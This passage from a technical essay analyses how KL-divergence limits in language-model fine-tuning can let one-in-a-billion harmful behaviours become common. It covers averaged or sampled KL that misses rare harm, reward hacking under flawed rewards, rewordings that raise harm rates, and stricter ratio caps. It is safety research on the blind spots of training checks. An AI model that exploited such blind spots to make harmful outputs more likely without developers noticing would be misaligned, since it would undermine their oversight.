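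They offer the statement as motivation and do not prove it. They argue that the KL penalty is high when the new model often does something that the reference model almost never does. That is true, but whether a penalty counts as high depends on the KL limit. Making a one-in-a-billion event happen half the time takes 9.67 nats, which is far above a limit of 0.01 but within a limit of 10. In their own example of the silent teacher, an unlikely behaviour did not stay unlikely.

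Their case against a total variation limit is much stronger. Under that limit, the model with the highest average reward raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions. If it also raised the probability of some other action, one could move a little probability from that action to one with a higher reward. This would not increase the total variation distance, because taking probability from the first action reduces the distance by at least as much as adding it to the second can increase it. The average reward would rise, so the original model could not have been the best one within the limit.

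Training to the optimum under a total variation limit always moves as much probability as the limit allows to the highest-scoring behaviour. For a KL limit of 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives a total variation limit of 0.0707. If the highest-scoring behaviour is harmful, training under that limit would raise its probability to 7.07%, whether its reference probability was one in a billion or zero, and even if it scored only slightly better than the best harmless response. Under the KL limit itself, a harmful behaviour with a reference probability of one in a billion could reach at most 0.079%, and only if the reward scored all harmless responses equally.

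## What happens when KL is averaged, estimated or reset after each update?

The exact bound requires K and q, but a developer has to estimate K from training logs or a sample of responses, and q is the probability of an event that may never have occurred in testing. Errors in K matter more, because the bound is nearly proportional to K but depends on q only through a logarithm.

### KL per token

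The bounds apply to whole responses, but training software often reports KL per token, as in the run that Latif and colleagues describe. A per-token figure of 0.001 nats can be mistaken for one that meets a limit of 0.01 nats. Over 2,000 tokens it adds up to 2 nats, which allows a one-in-a-billion event to reach a probability of 11.4%. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of how developers estimate KL, includes training runs with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. At that length, the same per-token figure adds up to 4.1 nats, and the maximum probability rises to 22.3%. A 2,000-token response stays within 0.01 nats only if KL averages at most 0.000005 nats per token.

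Multiplying the logged figure by the average length can also give the wrong K. Suppose half of the responses have 100 tokens and no divergence, and the other half have 3,900 tokens and 0.001 nats per token. If the software averages within each response first and then across responses, it reports 0.0005 nats per token. Multiplying by the average length of 2,000 tokens gives 1 nat, but the true K is 1.95 nats.

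A developer who trains without a KL term has no preset limit on K and must measure it afterwards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as recent examples of dropping the term, and the Kimi team as an example of keeping it for stability.

A model trained without the KL term can still stay close to its starting point. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, training with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure converges to the model closest to the starting one among all those that always succeed. If the starting model succeeds 10% of the time, that closest model is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, away. It makes every successful response ten times as likely, so a harm with a one-in-a-billion chance can rise to at most one in 100 million, whereas another model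 at the same KL could produce that harm 13% of the time.

The example also shows how strict a limit of 0.01 nats is. It would let the 10% success rate rise only to 14.5%.

### KL averaged over prompts

Developers usually also average K over a set of prompts. Suppose an update makes a one-in-a-billion harmful response certain on one prompt in 10,000 and changes nothing else. K is 20.7 nats on the affected prompts, but the average over all prompts is 0.0021 nats. A service with a billion responses a day would go from one harmful response a day to 100,000.

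The exact bound still holds for averages if p, q and K all refer to the same mix of prompts. At 0.0021 nats, the highest overall probability it allows is 0.019%, and the update reaches 0.01%. But the average barely limits what happens on any particular prompt. With an average of 0.01 nats, the model could give a harmful response every time to one prompt in about 2,070.

The mix of prompts can also change after the measurement. If the affected prompts become 100 times as common, perhaps because someone shared them online, the event's overall probability rises to 1% without any further change to the model. The average K rises to 0.21 nats, but the developer would learn this only by measuring again on the new mix. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by defining KL as the maximum over everything the agent might observe.

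Some evidence suggests that KL on one set of prompts predicts how a model performs on others. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned dozens of models on new tasks, such as mathematics and chemistry questions, and measured how far their scores fell on unrelated benchmarks. The KL divergence from the old model to the new one, averaged over prompts from the new task, predicted the drop well. A simple curve relating the two explained 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% for language models. However, the benchmarks measured common abilities such as general knowledge and writing code. An update that ruined the response to one prompt in 10,000 would hardly change a benchmark score, so these results do not show that KL on the new task predicts rare harm.

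### Estimating K from a sample

No one can add up the KL divergence over every possible response, so developers estimate it. The simplest method is to draw responses from the new model, take the logarithm of each one's likelihood ratio and average the results. This estimator, called K1, is right on average, but individual estimates vary a lot and can be negative, although the KL divergence itself never is.

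The K3 estimator reduces the variation. If r is the reference model's probability of a response divided by the new model's, K3 averages

r − 1 − ln r.

The last term, −ln r, is the K1 estimator. The average of r under the new model is 1, so adding r − 1 leaves the expected value unchanged. Adding it also makes each sample's estimate zero or positive.

Neither estimator can register a harm that does not appear in the sample. Take the worst-case model for a limit of 0.01 nats, in which the event has risen from one in a billion to 0.079%. A sample of 1,000 responses contains no harmful ones 45% of the time. The table shows what the estimators report when applied to whole responses. (Training code usually applies them to each token and adds up the results.)

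| Harmful responses among 1,000 | Chance | K1 estimate (nats) | K3 estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | −0.0008 | 0.0000003 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.0128 | 0.0126 |
| 2 or more | 19% | 0.026 or more | 0.025 or more |

The true KL is 0.01. When the sample misses the event, both estimators give values near zero, as if the models were practically identical, although harm has become 795,000 times as likely. The usual margin of error doesn't reveal the mistake, because it is zero when every response in the sample has the same likelihood ratio.

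A developer needs about 3,800 responses for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once, and about 126,000 to reduce the standard error of the estimate to a tenth of K. Sampling that many is feasible. But a rise in probability from one in a billion to one in a million adds only 0.000006 nats to the KL, and a developer would need about three million responses for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once.

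Computing some of the KL exactly can help. Both models give a probability for every possible next token, so a developer can calculate the full KL divergence at each position instead of using only the sampled token. If the harm depends on the first token, every sampled response then reveals the change, but the sample can still miss a harmful choice that comes up only after an unusual opening, because it may not contain that opening.

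### When the penalty does not penalise K

Developers also use these estimators during training, where the penalty's gradient has to move the model's weights in the right direction. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that an estimator can be right on average and still give the wrong gradient, depending on where the developer puts it. If the developer subtracts it from the reward, training treats it as part of each response's score. If the developer adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, the software differentiates the estimator's formula directly.

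The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with all four combinations.

| Estimator and position | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Wrong | Stable |

When K1 is used in the loss, its gradient averages to zero. A model's probabilities always sum to 1, so raising the probability of some responses must lower that of others, and the effects cancel out, leaving only noise. When training stayed stable, the Qwen model performed about as well as it did with no penalty, so a developer could set a large β and get no protection.

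GRPO, a popular training algorithm, uses K3 in the loss. At each token, its gradient is that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the new one. Limiting the divergence in that direction protects much less against rare harm. K1 in the reward also produced better models. With β at 0.05, the Qwen model scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions, which it had not trained on.

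The study also reports that widely used public software contains incorrect versions, and that none of the four combinations gives the correct gradient if the responses come from an older copy of the model. So a KL coefficient in a training configuration is weak evidence that K stayed small.

### How well can anyone know q?

If a sample of n independent responses contains no harmful ones, the probability q of a harmful response is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and it follows from setting (1 − q)ⁿ equal to 5%, which gives n ≈ (ln 20)/q for small q. Showing that q is below one in a billion therefore takes about three billion responses with no harmful ones among them. Those responses also have to be checked, and an automatic judge that wrongly flagged one in a million would raise about 3,000 false alarms.

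Much smaller samples are enough to show that harmful responses are possible. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models without trying to get around their safety training. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next token. It gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses per request.

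#### Sampling from a more harmful model

Angell and colleagues estimate small probabilities by importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful responses more often, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If half of the altered model's responses are harmful and their weights average 0.0002, the estimated probability is one in 10,000.

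This method takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, while 500 ordinary responses would include no event that rare 95% of the time. The method needs access to the model's weights and depends on a judge to recognise harm.

It also gives much smaller estimates, some below one in a billion, but the researchers could not check those because their comparison figures came from 10,000 ordinary responses per request. Even at a probability of one in 1,000, such a sample contains only about ten harmful responses, which leaves a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 0.18%.

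Rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful response far more than any of these errors. Another model wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability of a harmful response was about one in eight million, and the most effective paraphrase raised it to 28%. If only one prompt in a million used that wording, it would contribute 280 harmful responses per billion prompts. An estimate of q for one wording is therefore a poor guide to q for a whole service.

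#### Extrapolating to the worst prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the highest probability of harm among many prompts. It measures the probability of harm for each prompt in a small test set and examines how the highest values grow with the number of prompts. Under the paper's forecasting model, −ln(highest probability) shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

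Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the probability is 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. The researchers fit such a line to the ten highest values in the test set.

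Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the values. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text or keyword, which is easy to compute but may differ from the probability of harmful advice that someone could use. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test set.

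#### Tests at one in a billion

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used very small models, with one to four layers, and a much simpler kind of event. They measured how often a model that always chose its most probable next token would produce one particular token on random inputs. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, then limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model.

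Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that led to the target token. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts and recombined the parts as if they were independent, so it did not need to find such an input. A list of n records gives n² combinations, so tens of thousands of records give billions. Importance sampling was more accurate than QLD overall, and both beat ordinary sampling.

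Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates in that comparison with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because none of its sampled inputs produced them. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

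Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into stages. For example, nine stages with a probability of one in ten each give a combined probability of one in a billion. At each stage, the method keeps the samples of internal activity that have come closest to producing the target token and varies them to make new ones. Its estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered. It did better than QLD on most measures that treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, and worse on those that penalized underestimates heavily. Even the true probabilities are known only roughly at this level, since a one-in-a-billion token should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

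These are advances, but a single token from a four-layer model is far simpler than a harmful conversation with a large model. A rough nonzero estimate of q is enough for the exact bound. If the estimate is zero, any finite K appears to guarantee that the new model never produces the event.

### Resetting the reference

A deployed model may receive many updates, and the developer has to choose a reference model to measure each one from. This choice makes little difference over one update and much more over ten. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that the reference can be the previous version, the model from before reinforcement learning or some other model.

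Suppose each update may move the model up to 0.01 nats from the previous version. The table shows the worst case for an event that starts with a probability of one in a billion.

| Number of updates | Highest probability | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 7.9% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 6.6 |

If the reference is reset after each update, the event could become certain within 24 updates, whereas the same limit measured from the original model would keep its probability to at most 0.079% after any number of updates.

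The first update uses the full KL limit to raise the event's probability from one in a billion to 0.079%. The second update starts from 0.079%, so it can multiply the probability by nine within the same limit. Each update makes the event less rare, so the next increase requires less KL.

KL does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Ten updates of 0.01 nats can therefore end more than 0.1 nats from the original, and the event's probability can exceed 0.68%, the most it could reach at 0.1 nats. Total variation distance does obey the triangle inequality, so Pinsker's bounds for successive updates add up, to 21 percentage points after three updates and 71 after ten.

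Cohen and colleagues prove this with a short example. Suppose a trusted person never performs some action, while the reference model and the new model both perform it 0.5% of the time. The KL divergence is zero from the new model to the reference and 0.005 nats from the person to the reference, but infinite from the new model to the person.

#### Resets during training

The same thing can happen within a single training run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL penalty gradually came to dominate the objective during a long run and the updates shrank, so it periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model to let the model keep improving. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models to give shorter answers, also refreshes the reference at regular intervals to allow gradual progress but prevent a sudden collapse.

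Resets can work very well. In the experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a small model learned to summarise online posts. A separate reward model preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 62% of the time with a fixed reference and 78% with resets. (For one of the four models in the comparison, resets made almost no difference.)

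The paper also derives how resets change the penalised optimum. Each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β), up to a normalising constant, and the result becomes the next reference. After i rounds, the optimum is the same as after one round with a penalty of β/i. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.2, one round can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to at most 150 in a billion. Four rounds are equivalent to one round with β = 0.05, which can raise it to at most 33%.

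In both cases the event's probability reaches its maximum only if every update raises it. But developers often reuse the same reward model or judge, so a mistake that makes the event more likely in one round is likely to do the same in the next.

A developer can still reset the reference during training if the final check measures K from the original model, but all the updates must then share one limit. With a shared limit of 0.01 nats, a skill's success rate could rise from 10% to at most 14.5%. Ten updates of 0.01 nats each, measured from the previous version, could raise it to about 73%, but they could also raise the probability of a harmful event from one in a billion to 34.9%.

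## Which limits would keep a rare event rare?

KL divergence weights each response by how often the new model produces it, so a rare response can become thousands of times as likely while adding almost nothing to the divergence. Other measures of distance count large likelihood ratios more heavily. Limits on some of these measures would keep the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to a few in a billion, but they would also restrict changes that developers want.

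### What each measure guarantees

Max divergence is the log of the largest likelihood ratio over all responses. If it is at most D, then P(y) ≤ e^D × Q(y) for every response y, and adding this up over the harmful responses gives

p ≤ e^D × q.

With D at 0.01, a one-in-a-billion event can rise to at most 1.01 in a billion. The same multiplicative bound applies to every event. But it limits only increases, so a behaviour with a reference probability just under 1% could still disappear.

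Chi-squared divergence is the variance of the likelihood ratio over the reference model's responses:

χ² = Σ Q(y) [P(y)/Q(y) − 1]².

The increase p − q is the covariance, under the reference model, between the likelihood ratio and a variable that is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for the rest. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which are √χ² and √(q(1 − q)). Dropping the factor 1 − q gives the bound that Gerchinovitz and colleagues state:

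p ≤ q + √(qχ²).

With a chi-squared limit of 0.01, the event's probability can reach 3.2 in a million, about 1/250 of what a KL limit of 0.01 nats allows. The model that makes the event as likely as that KL limit allows has a chi-squared divergence of about 630.

Rényi divergence connects KL with max divergence. For an order α greater than 1, it is

D = ln[Σ P(y)^α Q(y)^(1−α)] / (α − 1).

It approaches max divergence as α grows and KL as α falls to 1. By Jensen's inequality, the harmful responses alone contribute at least p^α × q^(1−α) to the sum. The whole sum is e^((α−1)D), so p^α × q^(1−α) cannot be larger than that, and

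p ≤ (q × e^D)^((α−1)/α).

The exponent determines how much a small q lowers the bound. It is 0.9 at order 10, 0.5 at order 2 and 0.09 at order 1.1. With D at 0.01, the corresponding bounds are 8 in a billion, 32 in a million and 15%. As α approaches 1, the exponent falls to zero and the bound rises to 100%, however small q is. KL divergence is this limiting case. Its exact bound still falls as q falls, but only logarithmically, which is slower than any power of q.

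The formula overstates the maximum because it ignores the harmless responses, which contribute nearly 1 to the sum. Including them lowers the three figures to 6.3 in a billion, 3.2 in a million and 0.04%. The last figure is close to the KL maximum of 0.079%.

A limit of 0.01 nats on KL(Q‖P), the divergence from the reference model to the new one, still allows the event a probability of about 1.0% under the new model, however rare it was under the reference model.

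These limits are set to the same number, but they are not equally strict. KL divergence is an average of log probability ratios, and max divergence is the largest of them, so any model with a max divergence of at most 0.01 also has a KL divergence of at most 0.01. A model that meets the KL limit, however, can have a much larger max divergence. The table therefore also shows how much each limit restricts a useful skill with a 10% success rate, and what happens if each limit is just loose enough for that rate to double.

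| Measure | Highest harm rate at 0.01 | Highest success rate at 0.01 | Limit that lets the success rate double | Highest harm rate at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max divergence | 1.01 in a billion | 10.1% | 0.69 | 2 in a billion |
| Rényi, order 10 | 6.3 in a billion | 11.2% | 0.51 | 13 in a billion |
| Chi-squared | 3.2 in a million | 13.0% | 0.11 | 11 in a million |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.079% | 14.5% | 0.044 | 0.32% |
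| KL(Q‖P) | 1.0% | 14.8% | 0.037 | 3.6% |

The harm rate starts at one in a billion in every row. At 0.01, KL permits a harm rate about 790,000 times higher than max divergence does. Max divergence is the strictest limit at 0.01, but that does not explain the gap, because KL still permits a rate about 1.6 million times higher when both limits let the success rate double.

### Building a cap into the system

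A sample of responses cannot establish a limit on max divergence, because the response with the largest ratio may not be in the sample. Developers have to enforce the limit in how the system generates its output.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, developed methods of this kind to stop models from copying protected works. For each work, the reference is a model that did not train on it and is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long passage from it. They call a model k-near access-free if its divergence from this reference is at most k bits on every prompt (one bit is 0.69 nats). If the divergence used is max divergence, the model is at most 2^k times as likely as the reference to reproduce the work.

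They also allow KL divergence, but only if the log likelihood ratio stays close to its average except with some small probability δ, which is added to the bound. For a one-in-a-billion harm, δ would have to be around one in a billion too. In the worst-case model at 0.01 nats, the harmful responses have log ratios far above the average, so δ is 0.079% and the bound is no better than before.

#### Filtering whole responses

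One of their algorithms, CP-k, adds a cap to an existing model. With a single reference, the system draws a response from the new model, computes its likelihood ratio and discards it if the ratio is above some number c. It then draws again until a response passes. If a share ν of draws pass, no response becomes more than c/ν times as likely as under the reference, and so

p ≤ cq/ν.

A filter like this makes a small KL limit far more useful. With c at 1,000 and a limit of 0.01 nats, responses that are more than 1,000 times as likely as under the reference make up at most 0.17% of draws, so the filter rejects no more than that. The one-in-a-billion event can then reach a probability of only about one in a million, compared with 0.079% without the filter.

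A smoother version of the algorithm accepts each response with probability cQ(y)/P(y), or always if that value is above 1. When c is 1, the share of responses accepted is exactly one minus the total variation distance. At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that this share is at least 92.9%, so the filtered model can make no event more than 1.08 times as likely as the reference does. The same limit applies to good answers, so such a strict filter removes almost everything the new model has learned.

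The filter requires running both models, and the system cannot show a response until it is complete.

The guarantee is also only relative to the reference. If a user includes a protected text in the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, the reference will repeat it too, and Vyas and colleagues consider this acceptable. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can be near access-free and still enable verbatim copying, but adds that the definition may give useful protection in practice.

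#### Choosing at random from the best responses

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, also caps the ratio. It chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction of the reference model's actions, such as the top tenth, rather than always choosing the highest-scoring action. With the top tenth, no action can become more than ten times as likely, however wrong the scores are. A KL limit loose enough to allow this quantilizer, 2.3 nats, would let a one-in-a-billion event reach a probability of about 13%.

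A simple version draws 100 responses from the reference model and returns one of the ten best at random. On average, 100q of the draws are harmful. Even if all of them are among the ten best, the system returns a harmful one with probability at most 100q/10, or 10q. Similarly, best-of-n sampling returns a harmful response with probability at most nq.

#### Anchored Decoding

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, limit divergence token by token. They pair a large model that may have memorised protected books with a smaller "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Their main method limits KL divergence from the safe model, and a variant limits max divergence. In the variant, each possible next token has probability

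min[c × P(y), e^k × Q(y)].

P is the large model, Q is the safe model, k is the budget for this token and c is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the next word of a memorised sentence has a probability of 90% under the large model and 0.1% under the safe one. If k is 2 nats, the system can give that word a probability of at most 0.74%. The remaining probability goes to the other words, roughly in the large model's proportions unless they reach their own caps.

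Log ratios add up over the tokens, so if the token budgets total at most K, no response can be more than e^K times as likely as under the safe model. Unlike the chain rule for KL, this bound holds for every response, not just on average. At each step, the system subtracts the largest log ratio among all possible next tokens from the budget and carries forward what is left. It starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks memorised, because copying tends to begin early in a response.

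He and colleagues tested budgets from 0.1 to 20 nats per token, with responses of up to 200 tokens. Over 200 tokens, the smallest budget adds up to 20 nats, enough for a one-in-a-billion event to reach 48.5% even when the budget limits max divergence. But exact passages are much rarer. If the safe model gives each token of a 50-token passage a 5% chance, the whole passage has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵. At 0.1 nats per token, the system can multiply that probability by at most 150. At 3 nats per token, the bound for this passage is above 100%.

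He and colleagues tested the main method with Llama 3.1 70B as the large model. Among settings that removed at least 75% of the large model's extra copying compared with the safe model, the best scored 0.53 for factual accuracy and 4.02 out of 5 for fluency. The safe model alone scored 0.09 and 3.0, and the best competing method scored 0.44 and 3.77. Generation was about 1.1 times slower than with the large model alone. The max-divergence variant offered a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy.

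They warn that the method may suppress rare facts as well as copied text. In both cases, the large model assigns a high probability to text that is unlikely under the safe model, so the likelihood ratio does not distinguish them.

### Penalising large ratios during training

Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty is a milder change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the two in five settings where training on a flawed reward leads to bad behaviour, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. With each penalty at its best strength, chi-squared often achieved a higher true reward than KL. The paper attributes this to the chi-squared penalty growing faster as a response becomes more likely than it was under the reference. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely adds about 1,000 to chi-squared per unit of the new model's probability, but only 6.9 to KL.

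This difference matters most for heavy-tailed rewards, where a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward within any KL limit. The covariance argument for the chi-squared bound also works with a reward in place of the harmful event:

increase in average reward ≤ √(χ² × variance of the reward under the reference model).

The earlier example of a heavy-tailed reward, which exceeds t with probability 1/t³, has a variance of 0.75. Under a chi-squared limit of 0.01, its average can rise by at most 0.09. The change that raised the average by about 15 with only 0.0003 nats of KL has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million. If the reward's variance is infinite, the chi-squared bound does not limit how far the average can rise.

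A chi-squared penalty also changes the optimum. Maximising average reward minus β × χ² makes the likelihood ratio grow in proportion to the reward, not exponentially. If rewards lie within a range of width R, no response can become more than 1 + R/(2β) times as likely. With R = 1 and β = 0.05 this is 11 times, compared with 485 million for a KL penalty. (The same β is not equally strong in the two penalties, so the figures show the difference in growth and not a fair contest.)

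The guarantee again depends on training reaching the optimum. A sample estimate of chi-squared can also miss rare responses, as a sample estimate of KL can.

### Why clipping is not a cap

Many developers already use likelihood ratios in training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) divides each sampled token's probability by its probability before the update. Once this ratio moves outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that training favours, PPO "clips" it, which removes that token's contribution to the gradient. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes this kind of clipping as the dominant approach for language models.

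Clipping removes one reason to push the ratio further, but it does not bound the ratio. All tokens depend on the same weights, so updates made for other tokens can still move it. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that a ratio already outside the clipping range can move further out. In a simulated robot task with a range of 0.9 to 1.1, *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) found ratios as high as 4.5 and as low as 0.007. The deviations grew as the algorithm made more passes over the same data.

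Clipping can also miss rare harm in other ways. PPO computes ratios only for sampled tokens, so it does not check a harmful token that is never sampled. It also measures each ratio against the previous version of the model, not a fixed reference. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that clipping with a range of 1 ± ε keeps the KL divergence of a small update on the order of ε², but KL divergence is an average. Even a strict cap of 1.2 on every token's ratio would let a 100-token response become 83 million times as likely in one update.

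Researchers who work on clipping mostly want it to be less strict for rare tokens. *BandPO* (2026) points out that the allowed increase shrinks in proportion to a token's old probability, so training cuts off useful rare choices too early. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a structural flaw and proposes directly limiting the total variation or KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities. Such a limit may well improve learning, but a total variation limit of 0.01 lets a one-in-a-billion token rise to 1%.

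*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also argues that clipping discards the most informative parts of the training signal, and it penalises the variance of the ratio instead. This variance, measured over the old model's tokens, is the chi-squared divergence, so penalising it should at least help keep rare events rare.

### Limiting how many prompts get worse

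Another approach limits how often safety deteriorates rather than how much it deteriorates on average. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) take a set of prompts with known safe responses and measure how much fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of each safe response. Their constraint allows this drop to exceed 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples.

A count of violations has no useful gradient, so the method uses a smooth upper bound instead. With the settings in the main experiments, each example contributes ten times its loss, or zero if the safe response became more likely. The constraint then requires the average loss, with negative losses counted as zero, to be at most 0.005. By Markov's inequality, no more than 5% of the examples can have a loss above 0.1. This is still a limit on an average, but gains on easy prompts can no longer cancel out losses on others.

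At each training step, the method changes the update only as much as the constraint requires. Entesari and Fazlyab tested it on training data in which half the examples were harmful. The table shows results for Qwen-3.5-4B after training on one of two tasks. "Harmful" is the share of 700 harmful prompts whose responses the safety classifier flagged.

| Model | Harmful, sentiment task | Accuracy, sentiment task | Harmful, mathematics task | Accuracy, mathematics task |
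|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| With the constraint | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The constraint prevented nearly all of the deterioration. It reduced accuracy only slightly on the sentiment task, but it eliminated most of the improvement in mathematics and roughly doubled the time per training step.

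The method addresses a different kind of rarity from the one-in-a-billion event. It limits the average loss over 5,000 safety examples, so a single example could use up the whole allowance with a loss of 25, which would make its safe response 72 billion times less likely. For each prompt, the method protects the probability of only one safe response, and that probability may be tiny to begin with. It places no direct limit on harmful responses, so one could become far more likely without using the allowance, as long as its extra probability came from responses outside the safety set.

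### What a ratio cap costs

A cap on the likelihood ratio applies equally to useful and harmful responses. To raise a model's success rate on a hard problem from 0.1% to 50%, a developer must allow a ratio of 500, which also lets a one-in-a-billion harm rise to 500 in a billion. This is still far better than a KL limit. The same improvement requires a limit of at least 2.76 nats, which could let the harm reach 15%. But if the model initially succeeds once in a million attempts, reaching 50% requires a cap of 500,000, and the harm can then reach 0.05%.

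Small per-token ratios also multiply over a response, so a cap of 1.01 per token allows a ratio of 440 million over 2,000 tokens. A 2,000-token response stays within a ratio of 2 only if its log ratio averages at most 0.00035 nats per token.

Repeated updates are much less of a problem under a max-divergence limit than under a KL limit. If each of ten updates has a max divergence of at most 0.01 from the previous version, the total is at most 0.1, and a one-in-a-billion event stays below 1.11 in a billion. Ten updates with a KL limit of 0.01 nats each could raise the probability of the same event to 34.9%.

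Without knowing q, the event's probability under the reference, a developer can promise that no event will be more than twice as likely as under the reference. Turning this promise into a rate requires q, and any error in q throws the bound off by the same factor. If the reference model produces some harm once in a million responses and the developer believes it is once in a billion, the true bound is 1,000 times higher than the developer thinks. With the exact KL bound at 0.01 nats, the same mistake makes the true bound only twice as high as the developer thinks, though that bound is far higher in both cases.
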